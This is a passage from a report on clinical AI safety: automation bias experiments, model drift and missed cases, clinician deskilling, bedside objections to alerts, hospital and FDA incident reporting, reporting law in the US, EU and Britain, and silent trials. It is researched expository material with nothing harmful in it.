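Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested another remedy in *Who Goes First?*, an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first therefore weakens automation bias, but also leads radiologists to follow less of the AI's correct advice. It might be worth doing on a sample of cases just to detect shifts, because it gives the hospital two independent readings to compare.

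### Explanations that did not expose a biased model

Regulators have hoped that clinicians would catch a faulty model if they could see its reasoning. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from hospitals in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of real patients with respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and decided whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, their diagnoses were correct about 73% of the time.

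Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised participants' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps, coloured overlays marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model, and their accuracy rose by 4.4 points.

The researchers also built models with deliberate biases. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it shows about the model. A doctor who sees colour over the collarbone may take it for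 a quirk of the display.

Each participant saw only six AI predictions, too few to learn that the model always rated pneumonia as likely in old people. A doctor who used it for months might notice the pattern. The experiment shows that heatmaps are a poor way to catch a bias in a single case, and hospitals would mostly use them one case at a time.

Heatmaps may not add much to a good model either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and an overlay. The gain from adding the overlay was not statistically significant. In the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, a plain list of situations in which a model fails helped non-clinicians, so such a list may be a better use of screen space.

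### Wrong advice from a chatbot

Language models produce fluent explanations, which could make their mistakes more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

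Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received errors in three of the six cases, a gap of 14 points across all six cases after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases where they appeared, physicians lost about 28 points on each of those. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who read a wrong recommendation could have been around 40 points. OpenAI has since replaced the model, but that hardly affects the result, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

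*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of a remedy. The 72 physicians, all with AI training, worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians were also told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, and saw a traffic-light colour and a rating for each recommendation, with the ratings supplied by three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The trial can't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light made the difference. The traffic light also depends on the other models detecting the error, so it would show green if they all missed an error about a new disease.

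Telling doctors to trust AI less would also cause problems. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Unlike the physicians in Pakistan, who followed bad advice, those in this trial gained little from advice that was mostly good.

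Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) points out. Studies with real patients are more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial, looked for signs that physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments. A program trained to identify which notes came from physicians who had the chatbot's help did little better than guessing. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the test would not have detected a few copied errors among many notes.

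*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, another 2026 trial, found that clinicians with a language model's help wrote better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis. For the most serious alerts, an expert panel judged the quality of the advice and then whether the clinician had been justified in following or ignoring it. Hospitals could do the same for a small sample of cases, because a count of how often staff override a system doesn't show whether the staff were right.

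### Mistakes that survive a doctor's review

Clinicians who review an AI draft catch some kinds of error much better than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial at a children's emergency department. The researchers compared 59 discharge documents that staff assembled from templates with 58 that a language model drafted and clinicians reviewed.

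The clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 additions that the record did not support, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. An invented fact stands out to someone who has just seen the child. A wrong expansion is harder to spot because its abbreviation does appear in the original note. "OM", for example, could stand for otitis media, an ear infection, or osteomyelitis, a bone infection. A doctor who knows that the child had earache may read "osteomyelitis" quickly and see the "otitis media" she expects.

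The reviewers judged none of the discrepancies in the doctors' final records to be seriously consequential. The study covered one hospital and found few errors of each kind, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, a governance committee that looked only at the share of drafts clinicians had edited (83%) would think the review was working well. Yesil recommends comparing the unedited drafts with the final records to find the errors that clinicians miss. Developers could also leave abbreviations unchanged unless the hospital has supplied their meanings, although the study tested neither idea.

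Thorough review takes time, and hospitals often buy drafting software to save time. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small trial at Kyoto University Hospital in 2025, physicians who edited AI drafts finished discharge summaries about a minute faster on average than those who wrote them from scratch. That difference could have been due to chance, and the physicians who edited AI drafts took longer over referral letters. Staff may feel pressed to skim drafts if their hospital has already counted on large time savings.

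### Missed cases

Clinicians can object to a false alarm because they see it, but when the system misses a case, they get no alert. To discover the miss, someone has to diagnose the patient another way and then check whether the system had given an alert.

Missed cases are also usually much rarer than false alarms. The imaginary heart-attack model from earlier in the report had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in 3,000 patients, 150 of whom had a heart attack. It missed 30 and gave 285 false alarms. If its specificity fell by 10 percentage points, staff would get 285 more false alarms. If its sensitivity fell by 20 points, they would have 30 more missed heart attacks to discover, spread over the whole department.

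Suppose a clinician sees ten patients a year with a certain condition, and the system's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%. The chance of k misses among ten patients, when the system misses each with probability p, is

P(k) = 10! / (k! × (10 − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k)

With p = 0.2, the chances of zero, one, two and three misses add up to 88%, which leaves 12% for four or more.

| | One clinician, 10 cases a year | Fifty clinicians, 500 cases a year |
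|---|---|---|
| Expected misses at 80% sensitivity | 2 | 100 |
| Expected misses at 60% sensitivity | 4 | 200 |
| Chance of at least the higher number if nothing has changed | 12% | Practically zero |

Four misses in a year would be weak evidence of a fault, because a clinician would see four or more in about one year in eight even without one. After the fall in sensitivity, she would still see three or fewer in 38% of years. In practice she would learn of only some of the misses. If she heard about half, she could expect to hear of one a year before the fall and two a year after it, but she would also hear of two or more in 26% of ordinary years. Fifty clinicians together would rarely see more than 120 misses in an ordinary year, so 200 would be unmistakable to anyone who pooled the counts.

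The University of Pennsylvania's health system had a decline of this kind during the pandemic. It uses a model to identify cancer patients at high risk of dying soon and prompt their oncologists to ask what treatment they would want near the end of life. In a 2020 trial by Manz and colleagues, the prompts raised the share of high-risk patients' visits that included such a conversation from about 4% to about 15%.

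*Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer during the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that the algorithm identified substantially fewer of the high-risk patients once the pandemic began, and that the decline lasted. The researchers suspected this was partly because patients were having fewer laboratory tests. KFF Health News put the decline at 7 percentage points in *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money, Turns Out To Require a Lot of Expensive Humans* (2025). Parikh told the outlet that the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation.

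No single oncologist was likely to notice. One who lost 30 patients in a year would have missed about two more prompts than usual, and a shorter list of dying patients is easily taken as good news. The model's AUROC and calibration did not decline markedly, so a committee that followed only those measures could also have missed the problem.

Comparing the model's predictions with patients' deaths revealed the decline. A hospital can do the same for other conditions by listing the patients who turned out to have the condition and counting how many the system had flagged. Wong and colleagues found the missed sepsis cases at Michigan this way.

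### Changes that the eye cannot see

Even an expert looking directly at an image can't see some changes. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial AI system on past mammograms from a UK screening programme. With its preset threshold, the system would have recalled 48% of women for more tests, compared with the 5% the programme actually recalled. A software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled the share of women the AI would have recalled.

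An upgrade of this kind can change the contrast or sharpness of every image. Radiologists may not notice, or may prefer the new images. They would soon notice if recalls tripled. But if an upgrade lowered the AI's scores, the system would recall fewer women and miss more cancers, and the radiologists would just have a lighter workload.

As a remedy, the researchers tested a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software. With those thresholds, the AI would have recalled 277 (91%) of the 303 women whose cancer the screening programme had found. A hospital can do this only if somebody tells the people in charge of the AI about the upgrade, but the engineer who services the mammography machine may not know that the AI exists.

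Models can also use information that people can't see. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. On chest X-rays, the models had an AUROC of 91% to 99%. Radiologists cannot tell a patient's race from such images. Differences in body mass index, disease or breast density did not explain the result. The models could still predict race after the researchers filtered X-rays so heavily that people could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

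Suppose doctors at one hospital often failed to diagnose a lung disease in Black patients, and a developer used their diagnoses as labels to train a model. The model could learn to give Black patients lower scores without receiving race as an input. A radiologist who saw one of these low scores would find nothing in the image to explain it. As with the retinal photographs, a change in the mix of patients could then lead to more missed cases without making any image look unusual.

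Developers can train models to rely less on such signals. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested several ways of doing so in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. The methods reduced the differences between groups on test images from the same source as the training data, but the improvement often disappeared on images from elsewhere. A hospital therefore needs to calculate the error rates for each group of its own patients, since its radiologists can't judge them by looking.

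### Loss of skill

Clinicians who use AI for a long time may become worse at the task themselves, and so less able to tell when the AI is failing. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it.

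The comparison included only examinations done without AI. In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The decline remained after adjustment for age and sex.

This was an observational study, so something other than the AI may have caused the decline. Critics pointed out that the doctors had become much busier. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, and tired or hurried doctors could miss more growths. The patients may also have differed in ways that the researchers did not record. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. Heavier workloads or healthier patients would be expected to lower detection rates both with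 and without AI, so loss of skill is unlikely to be the only change. Three months also seems a short time for doctors with thousands of colonoscopies behind them to lose a skill, although they might have come to rely on the software to spot some growths.

Doctors may not expect AI to erode their skills. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* reports a small set of interviews in which loss of skill emerged as a possible risk, but most of the physicians did not fear losing their autonomy. No trial appears to have tested a remedy. The obvious one to try is having doctors work without AI at regular intervals. Many endoscopy units already record how often each doctor finds adenomas, so they could at least compare the rates with and without AI and see whether the unassisted rate keeps falling.

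### The dialysis patient in Nevada

Sometimes a clinician notices the problem but faces pressure to go along with the system anyway. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes the case of Adam Hart, a nurse at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada. An ambulance had brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's computer system flagged her for possible sepsis. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* adds that the hospital's protocol called for a large dose immediately.

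Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant her kidneys were failing. He warned that her body might not clear the fluid and that it could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who had overheard them ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

This is Hart's account. A hospital spokesperson declined to discuss individual cases but said that AI supports the judgement of its care teams and does not supersede it. The reports don't say whether the woman had sepsis. If she did, the alert was correct and the mistake was in the protocol, which required treatment based on the alert without accounting for her kidneys. In that case, retraining the model would not have helped, and the hospital would have needed to change the protocol, for example by requiring a doctor to examine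 the patient before anyone gives a large dose of fluid. At Duke, a doctor has to agree that the patient needs treatment before the nurses begin to track it.

Hart probably found it easier to refuse because he had worked at the hospital for years and a doctor happened to be within earshot. A new nurse on a night shift might have hung the bag of fluid. Other nurses told Scientific American about milder pressure. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative at UC Davis Health in California, questioned a wearable sensor before the health system introduced it, and felt that managers saw her and her colleagues as resistant to technology. The health system dropped the sensor after a trial of about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors.

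Training people to speak up may not be enough. Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned practising anaesthetists to attend a workshop on challenging colleagues' decisions either before or after a simulated operation that gave them reasons to object. Those who attended it first did not speak up significantly more than those who had not yet attended. The study did not involve AI, and nurses may respond differently.

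OR Manager (2025) reports that nurses' unions want formal protection for members who override AI recommendations. Nobody appears to have tested whether such protection makes nurses more willing to object. It would also have to cover the way hospitals measure performance. If a hospital tracks how quickly patients with a sepsis alert receive fluids, it will record Hart's refusal as a failure to follow the protocol.

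## How does a concern at the bedside reach someone who can act?

Adam Hart's objection in Nevada protected his patient because a doctor happened to overhear it. The governance committee and the developer would not have learned from the objection alone that the sepsis protocol might be dangerous for people with kidney failure. Someone has to write such a concern down, and someone else has to recognise that it involves an AI system. The report then has to reach people who can change the system or switch it off.

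### One report at Duke

Duke Health, a group of hospitals and clinics in North Carolina, manages more than 100 algorithms. Staff report safety problems with them through the same Safety Reporting System they use for other patient safety events. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) describes how this process should work. It is an insider's account, because Economou runs Duke's AI governance programme.

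Suppose the imaginary heart-attack model from earlier is running in Duke's emergency department, and the laboratory switches to high-sensitivity troponin on a Monday. On Wednesday a nurse gets an alert about a man with pneumonia and sepsis whose chest hurts when he coughs. The model puts his risk of a heart attack at 71%. His electrocardiogram is normal, and his troponin barely changed between two tests. The nurse has seen four similar alerts since Monday. A junior doctor starts to order a blood thinner, but a colleague stops the order, which makes this a near miss.

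The nurse files a safety report and ticks a box to say that AI was involved. The flag adds two people to the hospital's usual review: a clinical reviewer who understands AI and a central monitor from the AI governance team. They work with the model's clinical owner and model owner, the two people Duke holds accountable for each AI system. Here, the clinical owner might be a senior emergency doctor and the model owner a data scientist. Joyce and colleagues say that a hospital needs its own technical owner even for software it buys, and that some hospitals choose someone from IT. *AI Monitoring*, a blog post from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes organisations that share the job among a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional.

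The group then carries out a root-cause analysis to find the underlying reason for the error, so that the fix prevents a repeat. The clinical owner confirms that none of the five patients had a heart attack. The model owner finds that the model received a troponin of 31 for the man with sepsis. The new assay reports troponin in nanograms per litre, but the model takes it in nanograms per millilitre, so it treated 31 as an enormous value. Someone who looked only at the alert might have blamed the model, or the nurse for misreading it.

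Converting the units would remove the absurd values but not the differences between the two assays. The model's label says not to use it after a change of assay until the developer has retested it, so the owners switch off the alerts and the department returns to its ordinary procedure for chest pain. Joyce and colleagues recommend writing such a fallback plan before a system goes live, because improvising one while busy could cause new errors.

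The clinical reviewer records the event's severity, root cause, fix and potential for harm, even if nobody was harmed. High-severity events also go to the leaders of AI governance. Dashboards show the number of events by severity, AI system and location, adjusted so that leaders can compare them fairly. Staff can send other complaints, such as an alert that appears on the wrong screen, to a separate inbox that the AI governance team reads. The inbox is useful because a nurse may not know whether five odd alerts count as a safety event or a nuisance.

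The published description does not mention a reply to the nurse. She needs one because people stop reporting if nothing seems to happen, and because the reply contains safety information. It could be short: "You were right. The model misread the new troponin results. We switched off its alerts at 16:00 on Wednesday and told the vendor. Please use the usual chest pain procedure until we write again." The rest of the department should get the same message, since the night shift may otherwise be reassured by the absence of alerts.

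The process is too new to judge. Economou said in March that Duke was introducing the flag (*Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, Healthcare Innovation, 2026). Joyce and colleagues do not say how many reports the flag has produced or how long an investigation takes.

### What to put in a report

A reviewer can learn almost nothing from "The AI was wrong again." The table shows what the nurse in the example could have written and how each entry would have helped.

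| Item | The nurse's report | What the reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient context | Man of 68 with pneumonia and sepsis, chest pain on coughing, normal electrocardiogram | Judge whether the alert was wrong, and look for similar patients |
| Output | Heart-attack alert, risk 71% | Compare it with the score in the system's log |
| Version | 2.1 | Check whether an update caused the problem |
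| Time | Wednesday, 14:32 | Find the exact inputs the model used |
| What the clinician expected | A low risk, because troponin was steady at 31 and then 32 | See which evidence the model misread |
| What happened next | A doctor began to order a blood thinner and a colleague stopped it | Rate the potential for harm |
| Recent changes | New troponin test since Monday | Start with the likeliest cause |

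*From model failure to system harm* proposes that incident reports also include the intended use, the affected group of patients, the corrective action, whether the problem recurred and, where possible, the number of patients exposed. A nurse could not supply most of these, but the governance team could add them later.

Software could also fill in much of the form. If the nurse opens it from the alert, the program can copy the patient's number, the score, the version, the time and the inputs. She would then only need to write why she disagreed, what staff did and what had changed on the ward. Saving the output automatically also preserves the evidence, because a risk score may change 20 minutes later and a doctor who corrects an AI draft may overwrite the only copy of the mistake.

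### Where reports get lost

Many errors go unreported because nobody notices them. Raj Ratwani, who directs a centre for human factors research at MedStar Health, told the event covered by Healthcare Innovation that in simulations, 75% of physicians missed an error in an AI-drafted reply to a patient. In his organisation's tests of AI scribes, which draft notes from consultations, each patient encounter produced several errors. Even if staff noticed them all, they probably wouldn't file a safety report for each one. Joyce and colleagues suggest a thumbs-down button for outputs that look wrong, which would at least let a hospital count them.

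Staff may also notice a problem without realising that AI caused it. MedStar has a way to mark AI involvement in its safety reports, but Ratwani called it "a weak solution" because frontline staff may blame something else. A family doctor who receives a discharge summary with a medicine missing will probably assume that a colleague forgot to list it. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists similar obstacles for medical devices in general: people do not connect the event with the device, do not know how to report it, or work in places where reporting is unusual.

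The box at Duke therefore needs a "don't know" option. Some health systems already have governance staff or an AI expert review any safety report that might involve AI. A hospital with a complete inventory of its AI systems could check every safety report against the systems in use on that ward at the time. The discharge summary would then be reviewed even if the family doctor had never heard of the drafting software.

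In a survey by ECRI (2026), a US patient safety organisation, 35% of 124 respondents were unsure whether they had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading in the past year. Another 31% said they had, and 34% said they had not. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. Respondents encountered AI scribes more often than any other AI tool.

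These percentages are weak evidence of how often AI makes mistakes. Most respondents were leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, who hear about problems from others and may rarely use the tools themselves. ECRI's announcement does not explain how it chose them, and people with a bad experience may have been more likely to answer. The 9% is about 11 people, and even if the sample were random, the true figure could plausibly be from 5% to 15%. Because the 9% is a share of respondents, it also can't be converted into a rate per patient. The most useful result is probably the 35%, because it suggests that many of the people responsible for safety cannot tell whether their hospital has had a problem.

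A report can also never leave the hospital. If Duke switched off the heart-attack alerts and told nobody outside, the next hospital to change its troponin assay would have to discover the fault again. Joyce and colleagues want hospitals and vendors to agree on a process for reporting safety concerns, in which the hospital's clinical lead deals directly with the vendor. They do not measure how often hospitals fail to tell vendors. The hospital also needs to name someone who can answer questions, since the first report often gives manufacturers too little information to investigate.

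Legal risk gives hospitals a reason not to report safety problems. Ratwani said that contracts for electronic health records typically contain a hold-harmless clause, which protects the vendor and leaves the hospital responsible, and he sees the same happening with AI. A hospital bound by such a clause may worry that a frank account of how its software misled staff will help a patient who sues. Joyce and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider legal protection for organisations that share this information.

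US law already gives some protection to hospitals that report safety concerns. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send reports to a certified patient safety organization, and courts generally cannot use material prepared for that purpose. This protection does not cover the patient's medical record or legally required reports. A vendor may also not learn about a problem reported confidentially unless the hospital contacts the vendor separately.

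### What the FDA's database contains

The FDA collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. Several research teams have searched it for reports about AI devices, and their totals differ widely, partly because the FDA doesn't mark which reports concern AI.

Researchers read 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021, and 184 concerned one model of mammography machine. Most reports described a failure to capture data, often because of a mechanical fault such as a moving arm or a broken part. An algorithm's wrong result was the main problem in only 25. Ten of the 18 reports about mistakes in using a device described harm to a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 about faults in the device. People may report their mistakes mainly when someone is hurt, so these figures don't prove that mistakes are four times as dangerous as faults.

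Five of those reports came from people whose home heart monitors showed a normal rhythm while they were having a heart attack. The manufacturer correctly called these errors of use, since the device detects abnormal rhythms, not heart attacks. But five similar misunderstandings also suggest that "normal" is a dangerous word to put on the screen. A developer who files such reports under user error may miss an easy improvement.

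In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues reviewed 429 reports and judged that AI might have played a part in 108 of them (25%). Another 148 (34%) did not contain enough information to tell.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a list of 823 AI devices. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. The paper states that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, but this cannot be right, because its own table shows that the four most frequently reported types of device accounted for 82%. Most AI devices had no reports. The review of 691 cleared devices mentioned earlier, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared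 Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found 489 adverse events, all involving 36 devices.

A device with no reports may be safe, rarely used, or faulty in a way that nobody has noticed. Many reports may mean that a product is popular or that its manufacturer is conscientious. Babic and colleagues point out that the database does not record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. A product with 50 reports in a million uses has a lower reported rate than one with 2 reports in a thousand, but the database shows only the number of reports.

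The reports are often incomplete or misleading. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date. Without the location and date, a developer cannot check whether the trouble began after a hospital changed its equipment. Two reports were classified as deaths of people using the glucose monitor. In one, the caller later made clear that the death was unrelated to the device, and in the other, nothing indicated that the device was involved. An injury reported after a false negative heart analysis turned out to involve an analyst's mistake rather than a software error.

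The database is even less suited to dataset shift. Babic and colleagues ask whether a device malfunctions if it predicts an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. One patient's result cannot answer this, because poor calibration shows only across many patients, and a form that covers one event and one patient cannot record it.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report quarterly on important changes in their training data and in how hospitals use their devices. They accept that manufacturers will not know about every change. For example, the vendor would find out about the new troponin assay at Duke only if the hospital told it.

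A recall happens after a manufacturer or the FDA decides to act. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 devices and found that use-related problems were the most common cause of recalls. Devices with information missing from their clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. This supports asking for test results before buying a device, although a recall also depends on someone finding and reporting the fault.

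### Injuries in sinus surgery

In 2026 Reuters reported on the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus surgery. In 2021, about three years after the device went on sale, Acclarent, then owned by Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to it. Until then the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions or other problems. According to these reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of the injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued.

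Reports rose from fewer than three a year (eight in about three years) to more than 20 a year (100 in a little over four years). An increase of that size deserves investigation, but the reports do not show how many operations surgeons performed with the device. If they used it eight or nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation would have stayed about the same. Press attention and lawsuits can also prompt people to report events they would previously have left unreported.

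The reports also don't establish which part of the system failed. Acclarent said the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest path between two points the surgeon chooses. A wrong position on the screen might come from that software, the equipment that tracks the instruments, or an error in matching the patient to the scan. In some cases, the display may have been correct and the surgeon may have made a mistake.

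Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use during an operation in which something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the device or its AI and any injury. Acclarent has denied the allegations in both lawsuits, and says in court filings that it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and noted that FDA reports are not meant to determine causes.

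Integra is right about what the reports prove, but the same gaps prevent anyone from using them to show that the AI is safe. To judge its safety, investigators would need the number of operations with each software version, and recordings of where the screen showed the instrument and where it actually was. The manufacturer and the hospitals are much better placed to collect these than the FDA or a journalist.

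### Who has to report what

The law places most of the duty to report on manufacturers. The table lists the main deadlines for medical devices, counted from when the organisation learns of the event.

| Rules | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Manufacturers | To the FDA: deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public |
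| United States | Hospitals | Deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, serious injuries to the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| European Union | Manufacturers | Serious incidents, to the national authority | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a serious threat to public health |
| Great Britain | Manufacturers | Serious incidents, to the medicines and devices regulator (MHRA) | The same as in the EU |

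US hospitals don't have to report malfunctions that injured nobody, but they have a good reason to tell the manufacturer. A manufacturer that learns of a malfunction must decide whether it could cause serious harm if it happened again and, if so, report it to the FDA. Duke could therefore trigger this legal duty by telling the vendor about the near miss. The duty applies only if the software is a medical device, so for many risk scores and drafting tools inside the patient record, neither the vendor nor the hospital has to tell the FDA anything.

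The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system, usually the hospital, must monitor it according to the instructions for use and keep the logs under the organisation's control for at least six months. If the organisation has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people, it must tell the developer and the authorities and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must inform the developer immediately, and then the authorities.

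Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data, including data from users, on how their systems perform for as long as they are in use. This could reveal a gradual shift that has not yet injured anyone, which the US system of individual reports cannot do. Developers who already monitor their products under the device rules can combine the two kinds of monitoring.

Article 73 of the AI Act sets a general deadline of 15 days for reporting serious incidents, or 10 days after a death. For AI systems that are medical devices, it applies only to breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination. Deaths and injuries remain under the device rules, so that manufacturers do not report the same event twice. If a fault made image-reading software miss a cancer and the patient died, the manufacturer would report this under the device rules. If the software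 systematically gave women a lower priority, the manufacturer might also have to report under the AI Act.

US and British law generally lets individual clinicians decide whether to report a device problem to the regulator. In Britain they can report through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. The EU asks its member states to encourage reports from clinicians and patients, and some states go further. Germany, for example, requires professional users to report suspected serious incidents.

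Great Britain tightened its rules for manufacturers in June 2025, while Northern Ireland follows EU device law. In England, NHS safety standards also require both the supplier of health software and the organisation that installs it to appoint a clinical safety officer and keep a hazard log. These standards cover software that is not a medical device, including some tools that US reporting rules leave out. A new troponin assay would belong in the hazard log before the laboratory switched to it, which is better than discovering the problem from false alerts.

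### Reporting beyond the legal minimum

In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes health systems and technology companies, issued guidance for hospitals in the United States. They asked hospitals to monitor AI after installing it and encouraged them to report safety events confidentially, for instance through a patient safety organization. Joyce and colleagues note that the guidance counts unsafe recommendations, declining performance and near misses as safety events. This definition is much broader than the FDA's and would cover the five false alerts at Duke. But hospitals are not legally required to follow the guidance.

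Clinicians can also report concerns to ECRI, whose Problem Reporting Network has collected reports about medical technology since 1972. In August 2026, ECRI added an explicit pathway for AI errors, including those that staff catch in time. The service is free and confidential. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report and tell the person who sent it what they found. If they identify a hazard, they inform manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. This closes the gap in Duke's published process and could also connect complaints from hospitals that have no contact with each other. The new pathway opened weeks ago, and ECRI has not yet published results from it.

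A voluntary network still depends on someone noticing an error and taking the time to describe it. The American College of Radiology avoids part of that problem with a registry that automatically collects results from certain AI tools in participating hospitals. The College sends each hospital an analysis of its own results and looks for trends across all the hospitals. Such a registry could reveal a rise in missed cases that no single radiologist would see, but only for tools whose results hospitals can check against a later diagnosis.

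A clinician who suspects a fault should report it to their own hospital first, because only that hospital can switch off the alerts before the next shift. Outside bodies can't act as quickly, but ECRI or the FDA can warn other hospitals.

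## Does joint work between developers and clinicians make care safer?

Developers and clinicians can look for faults together before a system goes live and while it is running, rather than relying only on people who happen to notice and report them. Some hospitals and clinics that did this have reported fewer errors or deaths. But they usually introduced a new system and a new team at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the team contributed.

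### Silent trials

Because a silent trial hides the system's output from the staff treating the patients, a wrong answer can't affect anyone's care. For the imaginary heart-attack model, the trial could go as follows:

1. Engineers connect the model to live records and store its scores where the emergency staff can't see them.
2. In the first few days, an engineer and a laboratory scientist check some patients' inputs against the original results. They look for wrong units, blanks and results that arrive too late to be useful.
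3. After some weeks, doctors who are not treating these patients review the heart attacks that the model missed and a sample of its alerts.
4. The emergency department picks an alert threshold, partly by counting how many alerts its nurses would have received on each shift.
5. The governance committee compares the results with limits it set before the trial and decides whether to turn on the alerts.

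These figures are less distorted than any the hospital can collect later, because once staff respond to alerts, successful treatment can make a correct alert look false, as in the earlier sepsis example. But the hospital can't learn from a silent trial whether nurses will read the alerts or how they will respond. It also has to decide beforehand what reviewers should do if they find an untreated patient in danger.

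### The medical algorithmic audit

In 2022 Liu and colleagues proposed the medical algorithmic audit, in which a system's users and developers look for its failures together. In the University of Birmingham's *AI in health*, Liu says that AI can make mistakes a human clinician would not, and that these often go undetected unless someone looks for them. The audit has six stages, and the last column of the table gives examples of what each could involve for software that finds broken hips on X-rays.

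| Stage | What the team does | Example for a hip-fracture detector |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Agrees on the system's purpose and the harms to look for | Emergency doctors name the worst error, sending home a patient with a broken hip |
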